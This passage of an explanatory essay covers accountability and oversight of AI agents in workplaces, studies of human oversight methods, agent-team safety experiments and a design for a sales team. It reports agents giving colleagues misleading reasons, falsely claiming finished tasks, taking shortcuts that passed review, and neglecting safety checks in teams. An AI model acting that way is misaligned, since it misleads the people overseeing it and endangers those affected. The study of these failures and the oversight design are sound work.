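| Healthcare, 6 workers | The clinician, with the system's advice | The clinician |
| Finance, 5 workers | The system approves or refuses the loan | The bank worker who faces the customer |
| Management, 5 workers | The system sets the expected course | The worker, who must justify any departure from it |

The gap was clearest in finance. One banker said of refused loans, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer could only apologise when the system approved one applicant and refused that person's friend, whose situation was very similar. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters. The system seemed not to account for these circumstances, and the managers had little means of adding them. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority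 asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has shifted to an AI system.

In the management cases, workers kept some formal freedom to disagree, but using it put a burden on them. A recruiting director said that once the system had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Lee and colleagues chose their three settings for contrast, so the 16 interviews can show how this gap between formal and practical freedom arises but not how common it is across workplaces.

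Dana is in the bankers' position when her customer phones to ask why she withdrew the offer. The manager may be in it too if an outside supplier sets the sixty-day rule, because as the agent's named owner she would have to answer for a rule she can't change. Before appointing an owner, a company should check that the person can at least pause the agent, suspend the rule in dispute and obtain the records.

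People may also want to understand a pattern of decisions, which an explanation of one decision can't show. A worker at a restaurant chain wanted to know why the scheduling system kept assigning the same colleague to the bar, and no explanation of a single shift could tell him. Dana might likewise want to know whether the agent retires her accounts more often than other people's, and she would need a count across the team to find out.

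An owner with enough power still needs to recognise an error. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose scientists were testing agents on routine research tasks. They describe three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it as it runs and steering it beforehand. The scientists knew the work well, but each method left something out.

In the auditing case, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the results for each fly and then across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed, and the scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the steps. The sales agent's rule could pass in the same way, because an account with no contact for sixty days may well be dead. A manager who checks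 only whether the agent was right will not learn that it never looked at the calendar.

The lead researcher monitored the work with a quick visual check. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so lines tracing their positions should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong. But Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between these programming languages can shift every label by one video frame, to the wrong moment. The lines still look right, so the check doesn't reveal the error.

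People steering an agent have to decide how much to tell it. Detailed instructions helped slightly in one small trial but cost more to run, and the project's supervisor worried that they would give the agent the solution. In an office, that would be welcome, but somebody has to think of the solution first. The manager can tell the agent to check calendars only if she knows that Dana's calls appear there, and in a shared workspace that kind of knowledge is spread across the whole team.

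### When everyone is responsible

Experiments with teams of agents suggest that making everyone on a team responsible for an agent may not work, even if knowledge is spread across the team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In the team, one agent managed the project and eight wrote the code.

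Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27. Treating only those 27 would bring the average to (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

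Teams of agents chose less safety than single agents built on the same model. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 points lower for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

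The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real patient data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing cases. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted statistically for those three behaviours. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so the adjustment supports this explanation without proving it. The explanation also fit the news task less well.

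They also tried several ways to close the gap in the sepsis task.

| Change to the team | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| Agents review work before it is accepted | No reliable improvement |
| Every coder is personally responsible for safety and must fix any problem | Did not close the gap |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the project manager | Did not close the gap |
| A group chat | Partial improvement for two models |
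| The project manager writes a safety document | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder is the safety lead and may change any file | Effective for three of the five models |
| A safety lead and a safety document | The only change that reliably closed the gap |

Two common policies, making everybody responsible and requiring agents to report concerns to whoever was in charge, did not restore the missing checks (second and third rows). The duty to report may have failed because agents that never test the whole system have few concerns to report. The safety lead had a duty to look at the whole system and the power to fix it. The team consisted entirely of Claude models, so the results are only weak evidence of how people would respond to the same arrangements.

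People do show a related habit when an agent joins them. A participant in Qadri and colleagues' study described asking for help in a team chat. The agent reacted to the message, and colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with it, when "really it's the agent and they're not helping me at all". If the sales agent put a thumbs-up under Dana's objection, the manager could easily make the same mistake. An agent's reaction to a complaint about itself should never count as an answer.

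### A workspace design for the sales team

A better arrangement for the sales team separates three rights that the owner-only rule gives to one person. The manager, as owner, sets the agent's goals. Any colleague can pause an action, and someone outside the team decides when the manager and the colleague disagree. Seven elements put this into practice.

| Element | Advantage of the agent that it answers | Main cost |
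|---|---|---|
| Visible identity | Information about who acted | Customers may take labelled messages less seriously |
| Notice to affected colleagues | Information and speed | Interruptions |
| Action number | Control of records | Storage, and rules about who may read what |
| Colleague's hold | Speed | Delay, including from mistaken holds |
| Owner's reply within a set time | Volume, and dependence on the agent | The owner's time |
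| Arbiter outside the team | Persuasion, and dependence on the agent | Another person's time, and less knowledge of the accounts |
| Repair | Speed, and control of resources | Staff time and some discounts |

The agent sends messages from its own account, labelled as the sales team's agent, and never under Dana's name. Qadri and colleagues recommend distinct markers and separate permissions for agents, because office software is designed for people, who can explain their actions and undo them. They based this on interviews and did not test it. The software should also accept new goals only from the manager's verified account, because Shapira and colleagues found that agents were vulnerable to people who faked their identity.

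Before the agent retires an account or withdraws an offer, ordinary software notifies the account manager and anyone whose calendar, files or bookings would change, then holds the action for two hours. The software writes the notice from the proposed edit rather than the agent's explanation, because agents in the *Trilemma* simulation often gave colleagues misleading reasons. Results from Paliskara and colleagues offer some support for a compulsory pause, since one of their effective remedies was a check that made agents read their peers' messages before committing. If the agent proposes 40 retirements a week, each of the eight account managers receives five notices. At two minutes per notice, this takes the team 80 minutes a week. Notices about every small edit would take far more time and cause approval fatigue.

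Each action has a number, like the identifier that Shi and DiFranzo proposed but did not test. The number links to only the part of the log about that action, because a full log is seldom readable. In one case in Passi and Singh's report, five agents working together on one geography question exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words. The record should also come from the systems that the agent changed. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the system's state showed that it had not. The numbers also let people count objections by rule and by account manager, which would answer Dana's question about patterns.

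Any colleague who sees a notice can place a hold by quoting the number and giving a reason that someone can check. A two-hour hold costs $15 in delay, as before, or $25 if the manager also spends ten minutes on her reply at $60 an hour. Wrongly retiring a live account costs $300, so holds pay for themselves if at least one in twelve is justified. However, in the sepsis experiment, giving every coder the power and the duty to fix problems did not close the gap, and letting anyone place a hold could likewise result in nobody doing so. The account manager therefore has a duty to read the notice, with a named deputy when she is away, while everyone else has permission but no duty.

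The manager has two hours to release, cancel or change the action, and must give a reason that the objector can read. If she doesn't answer in time, the case should go to the arbiter, who has until the end of the working day. If the hold simply lapsed, she could defeat every objection by staying silent, and if it lasted until she answered, one mistaken hold could block an action indefinitely. An eight-hour delay costs $60, which is worthwhile if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the account is live. Where delay does more harm, as with blocking a suspicious payment, the limit needs to be shorter.

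The arbiter could be someone in the company's operations department whose pay does not depend on how many accounts the agent clears. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Opus 4.1 teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent when they had an ethics lead who stood outside the chain of delegation and had authority over the team. That lead was an agent that took part in the work, whereas the arbiter is a person who rules on disputes, so the experiment supports combining independence with authority more than it supports this particular role. An outsider also knows less about the accounts, so they must be able to open the log, the phone bill and the agent's reports to the manager without asking either side.

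People need dedicated tools and a dedicated budget to repair an agent's mistakes. When Team Agent made a chain of mistaken edits in a shared document, people could not easily isolate them or roll them back. In the sales team, software can restore the record, but that alone doesn't restore a wrongly withdrawn offer. Dana may renew the offer on the same terms for a week without asking for approval, and the discount budget includes a small reserve for this that the agent can't spend elsewhere. Under this rule, the company will sometimes renew an offer to a customer who was leaving anyway.

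With these elements in place, Dana's objection goes differently. At 9:00 on Monday the software notifies her that the agent proposes to retire her customer's account. At 9:40 she places a hold and gives the dates of her two calls. The manager is at head office and doesn't answer, so at 11:40 the case goes to the arbiter. The arbiter asks the agent for its search of Dana's calendar, learns there wasn't one, and checks the phone bill. By 2:00 the arbiter has turned the hold into a ruling, and the customer has received nothing that Dana needs to explain.

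If Dana and her deputy both miss the notice, the message goes out at eleven, and only the customer, who is outside the workspace, can still object. The message must therefore also include the action number, an address that reaches the arbiter, and a promise that the old terms stay open while someone looks into the complaint. That promise gives a customer who was going to sign with a competitor within the hour a reason to wait.
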